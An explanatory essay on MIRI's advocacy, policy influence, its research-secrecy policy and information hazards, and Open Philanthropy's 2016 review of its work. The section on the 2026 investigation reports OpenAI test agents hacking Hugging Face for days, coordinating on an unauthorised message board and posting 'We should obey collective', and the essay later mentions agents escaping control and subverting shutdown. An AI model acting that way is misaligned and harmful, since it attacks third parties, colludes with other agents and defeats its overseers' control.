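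In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. It became a *New York Times* bestseller. MIRI says several members of Congress reported that the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. MIRI also thought it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence. The members' comments are better evidence of the book's influence than sales are, but they may have been made out of politeness, and MIRI did not say what any of the members did differently.

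MIRI's technical governance team works on agreements that governments could sign. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances in AI while keeping today's safe applications available. In November 2025 the team followed it with posts on how to limit computing power and what to do about countries that cheat. Team members also joined the working groups for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI, and one was invited to speak to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers.

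The code of practice is probably the closest MIRI's governance work has come to an official rule. But nearly a thousand participants helped draft it, and there is no public record of which provisions would be missing without MIRI.

MIRI has since widened its audience. *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) describes a daily MIRI news channel that also covers jobs, robots and privacy, in the hope that readers drawn by those subjects will take an interest in the long-term danger. It also points to a statement by Anthropic in June 2026 that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". This option closely resembles the off switch MIRI had asked for two years earlier. But Anthropic's staff and many outside groups were pressing for something similar, and no public evidence shows that the company took the idea from MIRI.

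### From an investigation to the Senate

An evaluator can influence a company by learning something the company has missed, or by making it harder for the company to ignore what it already knows. Once the findings are public, legislators can use them too. The investigation of OpenAI's rogue agents in 2026 shows both routes.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and coordinated on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main model as an internal prototype that the company never meant to release, so outsiders could not have tested it for themselves. OpenAI let in three investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. They worked on its premises for a total of six days, according to METR (2026),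 and focused on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July.

The findings then moved quickly.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |
| 3 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence, and quote the agents' messages |
| 10 September | The press names Cotra as one of the experts due to brief senators |
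| 16 September | Sanders hosts the briefing |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar unveil the bill |

Forlini (2026) confirms in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the reports came out on the same day. OpenAI says the outside assessment "informed its own analysis", which is direct evidence that the company used it. But OpenAI does not say which of its conclusions changed. Comparing its draft findings from before and after the investigators' visit would show how much difference the investigators made.

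The link to the bill is less direct. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' Senate office, quotes messages "uncovered by investigators", including "We should obey collective", but doesn't name the investigators, who may have been METR's, OpenAI's or both. A week later, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) named Cotra alongside the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the physicist Max Tegmark. So within three weeks of publication, at most 18 person-days of on-site work had helped put an evaluator on the list for a Senate briefing.

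Senators would have heard about the attack anyway. OpenAI was conducting its own investigation and had hired the security company CrowdStrike to check important findings. Sanders had been calling for a pause before the attack. METR and Redwood probably made the evidence more detailed and credible, but they did not create the demand for a ban.

METR may have influenced the bill more, though more slowly, through the safety frameworks it had promoted. Sanders' office quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development, and presents the bill as a way to hold the companies to them. California's SB 53 had built on the same frameworks a year earlier.

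METR's influence still depends on companies agreeing to give it access. OpenAI could have refused, and METR had no power to stop it from training its next model. A law could change this. In September 2026 the governor of California ordered his administration to speed up a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

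### Who should get the credit?

Sanders' bill is the clearest example of an official position close to MIRI's. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced AI until a new federal agency has set safety rules, and commit the United States to seeking international agreements. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

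The bill differs from MIRI's programme. Its pause could end as soon as the rules are in place, whereas MIRI wants development to stop until researchers have solved alignment. The bill also bans superintelligence permanently, but MIRI has said it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built it.

Sanders' office mentioned neither MIRI nor its book when it announced the bill. That doesn't rule out influence, because politicians rarely list everything they have read. But Sanders had already said in mid-2025, before the book came out, that knowledgeable people feared losing control of AI. Several other influences are more visibly connected to him.

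- The summer's accidents take up much of the announcement.
- At a panel Sanders held in April 2026, he cited the 2023 statement in which researchers and company heads compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, as Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* reports.
- Tegmark spoke on the same panel. He leads the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, which hosted Sanders and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon at a conference in September (Digital Journal's *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare US left-right alignment*, 2026).
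- Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, though only after its sponsors had announced it.

Public opinion was changing at the same time. In *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, Mowshowitz thought that people were already becoming more willing to say that AI might kill everyone, and that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made this gradual change sudden and much larger. MIRI also links the new global conversation to Coxon's resignation, the accidents, and calls for a slowdown from chief executives and more than a thousand employees. Some of those people may have formed their views by reading Yudkowsky years earlier. If so, MIRI influenced the debate through them, but it is hard to know how many would have reached the same views without him.

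Even perfect information would not settle how to divide the credit. Suppose Congress will pass a bill if at least three of five groups campaign for it. If all five campaign, removing any one of them changes nothing, so each has a counterfactual influence of zero, even though the bill would have failed if none had campaigned. If only three campaign, removing any one of them defeats the bill, so each has an influence of 1 and can truthfully claim the whole success.

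The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids both results. It is calculated by taking every order in which the groups could join one at a time, and crediting each group with the share of orders in which its arrival changes the outcome. The third group to arrive always changes it, so each of five equal groups gets a fifth of the credit. This is a reasonable way to divide credit, but a donor deciding whether to fund a sixth group should still expect that group to make no difference to that bill.

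Real campaigns are harder to judge because nobody knows how many groups are enough. MIRI says it is hard to measure how well its op-eds, podcasts and interviews work. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an account of lobbying by the campaign group PauseAI, describes the same difficulty with the group's meetings with congressional staff. One partial remedy is to look for official positions with a stated source. For example, Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports that Representative Don Beyer endorsed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. His endorsement links an official position to a particular campaign, but that campaign was organised by the Future of Life Institute, not MIRI.

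### Changing the debate without deciding the outcome

Advocates have made it easier to propose stopping AI. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports bills in the United States and Britain. But a bill changes what developers do only if it becomes law, or if they expect it to. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* judged that federal attempts to regulate frontier AI had "yielded no wins", and Fortune considered Sanders' bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

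Public support also helps less than it seems to, because many people want to restrain AI companies for reasons other than existential risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer cites research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists, which found that the public ranked existential risk last among potential concerns about AI, behind job losses and harm to human relationships. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* suggests that the surge of popular anger about AI was not going quite as safety advocates had hoped. Politicians who take up the advocates' cause also decide what to ask for. Earlier in 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to building data centres.

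Details of a definition that hardly matter in a debate can cause serious problems in a law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. The sponsors cite agents escaping human control, and their bill would ban systems that can subvert shutdown commands. If Reason is right, Congress would have to either outlaw products that many people use or narrow the definition, perhaps until it no longer covers the systems MIRI fears.

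An American law would still be only part of what MIRI wants, because a halt has to cover other countries too. Governments would hold the decisive leverage in any international agreement. MIRI could draft the terms and help persuade governments to sign, but it could not make them sign or enforce the agreement.

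## Why would a safety organisation keep its research or plans secret?

Before MIRI set out to persuade governments, it spent several years telling outsiders very little about its research. On Thanksgiving 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that the research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would stay inside MIRI unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, MIRI was the first prominent AI research organisation to end the practice of openly publishing all its findings.

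### What MIRI withheld and why

The policy applied to most new results, particularly those from the research programme MIRI had begun in 2017. Soares described the programme's themes but withheld the technical details. MIRI was looking for a more transparent alternative to gradient descent, the trial-and-error method that trains today's AI, and for ways to make parts of an AI's thinking easy to understand.

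Soares called the aim "deconfusion", by which he meant replacing muddled concepts with ones people can reason with. A child who hears that infinity plus eight is still infinity may try to subtract infinity from both sides and conclude that eight equals zero. Georg Cantor's mathematics, which any student can now learn, cleared up that confusion. Soares thought ideas such as "aiming" an AI at a goal were still as muddled as the child's idea of infinity.

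MIRI gave five reasons for keeping its research private. One was that it feared AGI would arrive before anyone understood how to align it, and thought its staff would make faster progress if they didn't have to explain their work. Another was that half-formed ideas help hardly anyone. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electromagnetism before James Clerk Maxwell condensed the subject into a few equations. Soares thought MIRI's research was, at best, like Faraday's notes, and that most scientists could wait for the equivalent of Maxwell's equations.

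A smaller reason for MIRI was focus, since researchers spend a lot of attention on how their work will look to others. MIRI also worried that its insights might help people build more capable AI. It thought this worry was slowing research, because staff avoided ideas they had not yet checked for danger. The policy let them share an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers before telling the public. At closed retreats, where everyone knew that their ideas would stay private for a while, researchers reported thinking more freely. The evidence that privacy helped is weak, because it consists of researchers' own reports, and a retreat also frees people from ordinary interruptions.

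Only the worry about capabilities depends on the research being dangerous. Soares said the policy had helped even when the fears turned out to be "paranoid or silly". However, haste, focus and half-formed ideas are reasons not to spend months writing papers, but they don't justify refusing to describe the work to a visitor who asks. Only the other two reasons could justify a rule against telling people.

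### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares used two pieces of mathematics to explain when an insight about alignment might be dangerous. One was interval arithmetic. Ordinary computer arithmetic takes a number and returns a number, usually with a small rounding error. Interval arithmetic takes a lower and an upper bound and returns bounds that must contain the true answer. For example, if a quantity lies between 3.9 and 4.1, its square root lies between 1.97 and 2.03. People use the method only to be sure that the error is no larger than they assumed, because it doesn't make any calculation faster. Soares thought MIRI should spread any insight of this kind as widely as possible.

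Probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use it to understand their algorithms. But the theory alone doesn't provide a way to recognise a cat in a photograph, and a programmer can build a network that does so without thinking much about probability. If an alignment insight contributes to AI in a similarly indirect way, publishing it might speed up AI by a route that nobody can foresee.

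He thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind of insight MIRI had, and concluded that MIRI should wait, possibly for a long time. An invented example shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose publishing an insight does 1 unit of good but has a 10% chance of also doing 20 units of harm by speeding up AI. Waiting a year would reveal whether the insight is harmful, but would reduce the benefit by a fifth.

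Publish now: 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1

Wait, then publish only if harmless: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

Waiting is much better. If the possible harm is only 2 units, publishing now is worth 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8 and waiting is slightly worse. The example assumes that a year is enough to find out. If it takes ten years, the insight may come too late to help anyone.

Soares conceded that the danger matters less if AGI is near, because developers wouldn't have time to turn MIRI's ideas into new methods. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how near AGI was, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if it came soon. Deep learning has since advanced very quickly without the new foundations MIRI was looking for, so the harm MIRI feared was probably less likely than it seemed in 2018.

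### The costs MIRI expected

MIRI listed five costs and expected them to be substantial.

| Area | Expected cost | MIRI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Fewer chances to attract researchers and try working with them | Would work hard to reduce it |
| Other people's research | Outsiders do not get insights that would speed up their work | Not very worried |
| Feedback | Fewer ideas and corrections from visitors and distant colleagues | Would probably bear it in full |
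| Funding | Donors cannot easily tell whether the work deserves support | Would probably bear it in full |
| Overhead | Social friction and the practical work of keeping secrets | Would probably bear it in full |

These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy earlier. By 2018 it had more money and no longer thought outreach was its greatest strength.

MIRI needed very capable young researchers, and recruiting them may have been harder than it hoped. In his paper on openness, Bostrom notes that AI researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publications build a reputation. He thinks this motive is probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing their ability.

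Losing feedback was especially dangerous for MIRI's kind of work. Soares admitted that MIRI had to judge its progress mostly by abstract argument, with little support from demonstrations. Outside critics were therefore one of its few ways to find mistakes.

### When true information does harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. The hazard can lie in detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or in a general idea, such as using fission to make a bomb, because a capable developer can work out the details. Even drawing attention to a published fact can be hazardous if it shows an attacker which of many possible weapons to pursue.

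MIRI mainly feared idea hazards, which are hard to contain because a researcher can repeat an idea in conversation or take it to another employer, even if the organisation locks up its files.

Trying to hide something can also draw attention to it. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Nonlinear, a charity incubator that summarised the literature on information hazards, warns against concluding too much from such stories, because nobody can count the attempts at suppression that succeeded.

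Nonlinear also describes a simple way to decide how careful to be. The decision depends first on how large an effect the information could have and, if it could be large, on whether other people already know it or soon will. Secrecy is most useful for information that is powerful and unlikely to come from anyone else. If others will soon have it anyway, restricting how people use it is more promising than hiding it.

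In his paper on openness, Bostrom says he thinks openness about safety techniques and goals is probably good. But sharing code and scientific ideas could narrow the gap between competitors just as advanced AI arrives, and a developer might then lose the race by using any safety method that takes extra time. This distinction does not settle whether MIRI should keep its research secret, because research on the foundations of alignment is both safety work and basic science. The case for openness about goals does count against secret plans, since outsiders can only supervise a project's goals if they know them.

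### One publisher is enough

An organisation's silence achieves little if someone else who knows the same thing publishes it. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call a version of this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning groups can act alone, the most optimistic group decides for everyone, and that group is likely to have underestimated the harm.

Suppose a result is too dangerous to publish, and each group with the result has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If n groups decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

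| Groups that know the result | Chance that someone publishes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

If five groups agree to publish only when a majority approves, the chance of a mistaken publication falls from 23% to about 0.1%, because at least three of them would have to make the same mistake. Real groups read the same arguments and share some blind spots, so a majority is wrong more often than this.

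Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. It helps keep dangerous ideas secret, but it also blocks many harmless ones. If each of 20 people has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking a harmless result is dangerous, there is a 64% chance that at least one will block it. MIRI's closed rooms came close to this arrangement. Soares wrote that ideas might leave them only after a lengthy process and with everyone's active support.

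### Fission in 1939 and 1940

Physicists faced the same problem with nuclear fission. In January 1939 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that uranium splits when neutrons hit it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany when the Nazis took power, saw that a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb might be possible if each split released more than one neutron. In early February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and raised the idea of withholding such results.

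By March, Szilard and Enrico Fermi, both at Columbia University, had evidence of the extra neutrons. Szilard and Edward Teller argued for secrecy. Fermi disliked it and thought a bomb unlikely, but agreed to follow the majority. Szilard and Fermi sent their papers to a journal and asked it to delay publication. In Britain, Patrick Blackett expected the leading journals to cooperate.

Joliot-Curie refused. His group had already reported that fission released neutrons, and he pointed out that news of related American work was public. His group's refusal was enough to end the agreement, and the Columbia physicists then published too. On 22 April his group published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission, easily enough to suggest that a chain reaction was possible. The modern figure is about 2.5. Two days after the estimate appeared, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office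 about nuclear explosives.

Secrecy worked better in 1940, after the war had begun. American journals sent papers on uranium to a committee organised by Gregory Breit, and authors agreed to delay publication. Some important work still got out, including Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson's June paper on their discovery of element 93, which pointed towards plutonium. But Szilard persuaded Louis Turner to withhold a paper on the plutonium route to a bomb, and Fermi reluctantly withheld his measurement of how few neutrons graphite absorbs.

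Fermi's silence may have mattered a great deal. In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured impure graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons for use in a reactor. The German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Fermi's figure might have exposed the mistake, though the German project also had far less money and labour than the American one.

The silence also had a drawback. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

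Szilard's secrecy was selective. He wanted the United States to build an atomic bomb before Germany did, and in 1939 he helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the bomb. Where secrecy worked, it had the support of journals and eventually a government. A small organisation such as MIRI can withhold its own papers but can't stop others from publishing theirs.

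### The cryptography findings of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar choice in 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had told the US government, had restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries (Anthropic, 2026). They also said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer encryption methods that should resist future quantum computers.

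Anthropic has published other cryptographic attacks. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described one on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES, neither of which affected any system in use. On 30 November the company also released a theoretical attack on some post-quantum methods, which would need an enormous quantum computer. Its choices fit a policy of publishing attacks unless they might threaten someone now.

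Partial secrecy also caused trouble. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, called for faster encryption upgrades. It cited private disclosures by AI companies but did not say which methods were weak. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes how, without this detail, people online feared that attackers would soon be able to break into banks. Cryptocurrencies plunged, and a US official said that "People don't need to hoard food", according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*.

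The government may also have wanted less research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies did so. The NSA has disputed reports that it asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

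*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser, a cryptographer, argues that cryptography is strong because experts have spent decades attacking it in the open, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She has an interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and Anthropic and OpenAI have an interest in quoting her. But both companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her argument.

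Bostrom suggests that a country may be unable to keep its weapons secret once they are more than about one generation ahead of its enemy's. Inventing faster would then give both sides more destructive weapons sooner, without lengthening the country's lead.

How far this applies to cryptography depends on how quickly people can replace the weak methods. Suppose replacing them takes 18 months and a hostile state would find the weaknesses by itself in 24 months.

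| What happens | Time for which systems are exposed |
|---|---|
| Companies find the weaknesses now, keep them secret and warn everyone to upgrade | None |
| The same, but the hostile state steals the findings after 6 months | 12 months |
| Nobody looks, and upgrading starts when the hostile state makes its discovery | 18 months |

Research helps in this example even if a thief gets the results, because it starts the upgrade. Governments could have ordered the upgrade without any discovery, but VandeHei reports that the companies' findings prompted the NSA to issue its warning sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own upgrades, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

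Secrecy about a cryptographic weakness can end once people replace the weak method. Alignment researchers have no tested replacement for today's AI methods, so MIRI's secrecy had no natural end date.

### Three motives that look alike

An organisation may keep a secret to prevent harm, to protect a commercial or strategic edge, or to avoid criticism, and it can have several of these motives at once. OpenAI, for example, left GPT-4's design out of its 2023 technical report, citing both competition and safety. All three motives lead to the same public silence, but they differ more in whom the organisation tells privately and when it stops keeping the secret.

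| Motive | Likely to tell privately | Likely to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | Anyone who can reduce the danger, including rivals | Once a defence is in place |
| Protecting an edge | Investors and chosen partners | Once rivals have caught up |
| Avoiding criticism | Sympathetic supporters | Once the facts look better, or never |

The cryptography case mostly fits the first row, since the companies told the government and urged everyone to upgrade. Withholding the discovery dates is harder to interpret. The dates might help an attacker judge how hard the weaknesses are to find, but they would also show rivals how fast each company's models are improving and let the public check the claim that the companies reported the weaknesses "promptly".

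MIRI had a strategic motive for secrecy, though it had no product to protect. Soares wanted to keep the option of sharing each finding only with certain groups, such as closed safety teams or a project committed to the common good. That could help a careful project get ahead of others, as MIRI's path to a good outcome required. He also wanted researchers to be free from pressure to justify their intuitions to a wide audience. He meant this to help them think faster, but it also protects bad intuitions from scrutiny. Nonlinear summarises an essay arguing that secrecy makes waste and favouritism easier, because leaders no longer have to make decisions they could defend to outsiders. Nonlinear's reviewer noted that the essay gives no examples, and that private companies develop products in secret without obviously failing in this way.

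Preventing harm is usually a weaker reason for hiding plans than for hiding research, because knowing a rival's plans rarely helps anyone build AI. A stronger reason to hide a plan is that opponents who know about it may be able to block it. But the plans that exposure would damage most include some that other people would have good reason to oppose, such as a plan to disable every competitor's computers.

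### Does secrecy silence the warning?

Some critics of MIRI's secrecy policy argued that it would hurt MIRI more than it would hurt anyone dangerous. People rarely change course without a detailed explanation, and an organisation can't know in advance everyone who needs one. Secrets also leak, and a large company or government can use a leaked idea quickly while revealing little of its own work. In their view, the safety community's advantage was that it could absorb and act on new ideas quickly, and secrecy would slow the spread of those ideas.

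The cryptography warning shows that people will sometimes act without seeing the evidence. Eight large technology companies backed the NSA's call on the day it came out. But the NSA is a trusted authority on codes, and the remedy already existed. MIRI had no comparable standing, and the remedies it wanted were much more burdensome.

The objection also overstates what MIRI hid. MIRI withheld its technical results, but its staff continued to argue in public that AGI could cause human extinction. In 2018 MIRI was not trying to persuade the wider field; Soares wrote that it was "simply and only aiming to directly make research progress". The loss of influence became more serious when MIRI turned to advocacy a few years later, because its recent research could do little to convince officials of its researchers' expertise.

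Former staff and collaborators have said that secrecy caused problems inside the organisation too. Jessica Taylor, who left MIRI in 2017, before it announced the policy, wrote that researchers were not supposed to ask each other what they were working on, because someone might have to admit to having a secret project. She wrote that they were supposed to describe their work to an executive instead, who could introduce people with similar projects. If her account is right, some researchers could not talk freely with their colleagues, although MIRI later justified secrecy partly by saying it would let them do so.

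A small team that worked with Soares in 2022 and 2023 kept quiet because it feared that his way of thinking might spread through other alignment researchers to OpenAI and speed up AI development there. One member later estimated, very roughly, a 15% chance that this way of thinking would be useful for building AI. Assuming it was useful, the member estimated a 15% chance that it would spread if the team was careful, and a 50% chance if the team talked to many people without publishing.

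Careful: 0.15 × 0.15 ≈ 2%

Talking widely: 0.15 × 0.50 ≈ 8%

While the project was running, the same person would have put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which makes the risks about 7% and 23%. The member concluded that the team had not had enough evidence for its fears and should have shared more. Soares replied that thinking he might have ideas that could speed up AI was very different from being confident that any of them would work. He also said the team was obliged to follow its own leader's judgement about privacy, not his, though the other members may not have known this. If so, some of them may have kept more secret than anyone had asked them to.

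## What can outsiders conclude about an organisation whose work is secret?

Donors found MIRI hard to judge long before it made its research secret. In 2012, when it was called the Singularity Institute, it published a great deal of argument, and Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, read most of it. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he used only public information to explain why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors.

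### Missing evidence in 2012

Karnofsky looked first for endorsements, reasoning that an institute with such important claims should have won over some impressive people if it argued them well. When GiveWell (2011) asked about endorsements in an interview, the institute named Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn had spent several days in the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, found none, and became a donor. Karnofsky discussed the arguments with Tallinn at length but remained unconvinced. He found no public statement in which Thiel agreed with the institute's specific views, and Thiel's talks suggested that he disagreed with them.

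An endorsement helps an outsider only if the endorser has examined the claim in question. Karnofsky, for example, suspected that Thiel gave the institute money because he liked its conference, or ambitious technology in general.

His second complaint was that the institute had few ways of finding out whether it was any good. A business gets feedback from its customers, but an organisation trying to prevent a catastrophe decades away has to look for feedback deliberately. Karnofsky suggested that it create a harmless invention that other people would recognise as an achievement and preferably pay for. He thought its supporters instead tended to attribute disagreement to other people's inferior rationality, which gave them little reason to improve their own arguments.

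Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, conceded that it had not tried very hard to get endorsements, had often argued vaguely and had been badly run in the past. Two former employees had stolen about $118,000 in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. But Muehlhauser thought commercial inventions would mostly distract the institute from its mission, and pointed out that nobody can get quick feedback on a forecast about the next 30 years. Karnofsky counted Muehlhauser's candour in the institute's favour.

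They disagreed more about the institute's picture of the future. Karnofsky thought its research would matter only in a very specific scenario, in which AGI arrives in a sudden jump and pursues a goal its designers wrote into it. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the institute's distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless. He compared some of its work to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet.

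Muehlhauser replied that the institute wanted to assemble experts who could work out which research would be useful as AI changed, rather than rely on one design. The case for having such experts required only that machines would eventually do most tasks and would not necessarily do what people like. This makes the case less dependent on any one scenario but also harder to test, because hardly any result can count against a research group whose purpose is to be ready for whatever happens.

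Later developments have counted against parts of both positions. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work like Google Maps, which displays a route and leaves the driver to decide. Muehlhauser warned that companies would have strong incentives to build AI that acts by itself, and they have since built it. But Karnofsky also predicted that theory written so far ahead would probably be irrelevant, and the leading AI systems of 2026 do not have goals that anyone wrote down in mathematics.

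### "Even an infinitesimal chance"

Some supporters told Karnofsky that none of this mattered much. They said the stakes were high enough to justify a donation even if the institute had only a tiny chance of being right.

The arithmetic is simple. One of Nick Bostrom's cautious estimates is that human extinction would cost at least 10¹⁶ future lives. Suppose a donation has a one in ten billion chance of preventing it:

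10¹⁶ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10⁶

The donation is then worth a million lives in expectation, far more than any ordinary charity can offer. Karnofsky rejected this reasoning as a form of "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger gets money by promising a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems worth paying for. Muehlhauser did not defend the reasoning either, and said the institute's case was that the probability of a large impact was not tiny.

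Karnofsky also thought the institute might make a catastrophe more likely by encouraging people to build AI that acts independently. If the donation also has a one in ten billion chance of causing extinction, the expected gain disappears. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small well enough to know whether the chance of benefit or the chance of harm is larger. Secrecy makes the argument for donating more tempting, because outsiders have little evidence that could rule out a small chance of benefit.

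### The 2016 review

By 2016 Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy, which had far more money and time to spend on the question. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results of the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff, because a grant would pay for more people like them. MIRI sent four papers and the confidential result on logical induction.

Two of the funder's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each paper in detail. The funder also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Daniel Dewey, who ran its grants on AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand whether MIRI's research would make AI safer. The advisers and staff then met for a day to compare impressions. Dewey and Christiano, the two people who heard the confidential result, had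 both worked with MIRI before.

The funder thought MIRI had made limited progress and that its main research programme had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other research it might support, though it called the second judgement especially tentative. The advisers compared MIRI's total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They also strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, deep learning seems to be following roughly that path.

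The comparison with a student was a little harsh. It covered only a selection of MIRI's work, in which the funder had favoured recent recruits over older research that might have involved Christiano. But the review was not hostile. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, was the most optimistic of the advisers, and the funder took seriously the possibility that he understood something the others had missed. His optimism could also have come from overrating a problem he had spent years on.

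The funder gave MIRI the $500,000 anyway, partly to hedge against its own mistakes, since hardly anyone was clearly qualified to judge the research. Part of the money also compensated MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. The funder expected to renew the grant after a year, but said it would probably stop within two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research.

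### A prediction that protects the predictor

MIRI had warned the funder that reviewers would probably be unimpressed. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) includes the numerical forecasts Soares had made beforehand.

| Paper | Chance of "good" from outside reviewers | Chance of "meh" | Chance of "bad" | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
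| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 8% | 57% | 35% | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed reviews |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | 65% | 25% | The outside reviewer thought it technically impressive |

Soares's forecasts were reasonably good, though he was too pessimistic about the last paper, which is about how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself. He also predicted some specific complaints. For example, he expected reviewers of *Asymptotic Convergence* to say that it ignored obvious simplifications, and an adviser did ask why it had not taken a more standard approach.

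Yudkowsky expected a cool reception because he thought any technique people could eventually use to make AI safe would have a very simple core. He predicted that a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He would see difficult mathematics as a sign that MIRI was still flailing.

Soares may have been right, but this reasoning makes the research almost impossible to judge from outside. MIRI expected reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that is true, an unenthusiastic review is not evidence against MIRI, but review, the normal method of checking research, also cannot detect a failure. Soares's accurate prediction of the criticism shows that he understood the reviewers, but it doesn't show that they were wrong.

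Soares argued more specifically that the outside academics had read two preliminary steps without seeing the result they led to. He agreed that *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* were not especially compelling alone. *Inductive Coherence* described how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements while respecting the logical relations between them, and *Asymptotic Convergence* described how to learn from patterns in which statements turn out to be true. The obvious ways of doing these two things were incompatible, and MIRI's attempts to combine them led to logical induction, the confidential result.

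MIRI had also offered a paper on game theory that Soares thought had at least a 40% chance of a good outside review, but the funder left it out because it did not meet other criteria. Soares later called the choice of papers a miscommunication and said he had answered Dewey's questions poorly until late in the process. One critic found this hard to accept, writing that if Dewey could not see the value of the work after 100 hours and many conversations, MIRI looked more like a mystical tradition than a research group.

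MIRI might have been building a useful theory and explaining it badly, or it might have had little to explain. Both explanations fit the facts, and Open Philanthropy leaned towards the second without ruling out the first. This case was easier to judge than secret work would be, because four of the five results were written down and the researchers were willing to answer questions.

### One expert changes the picture

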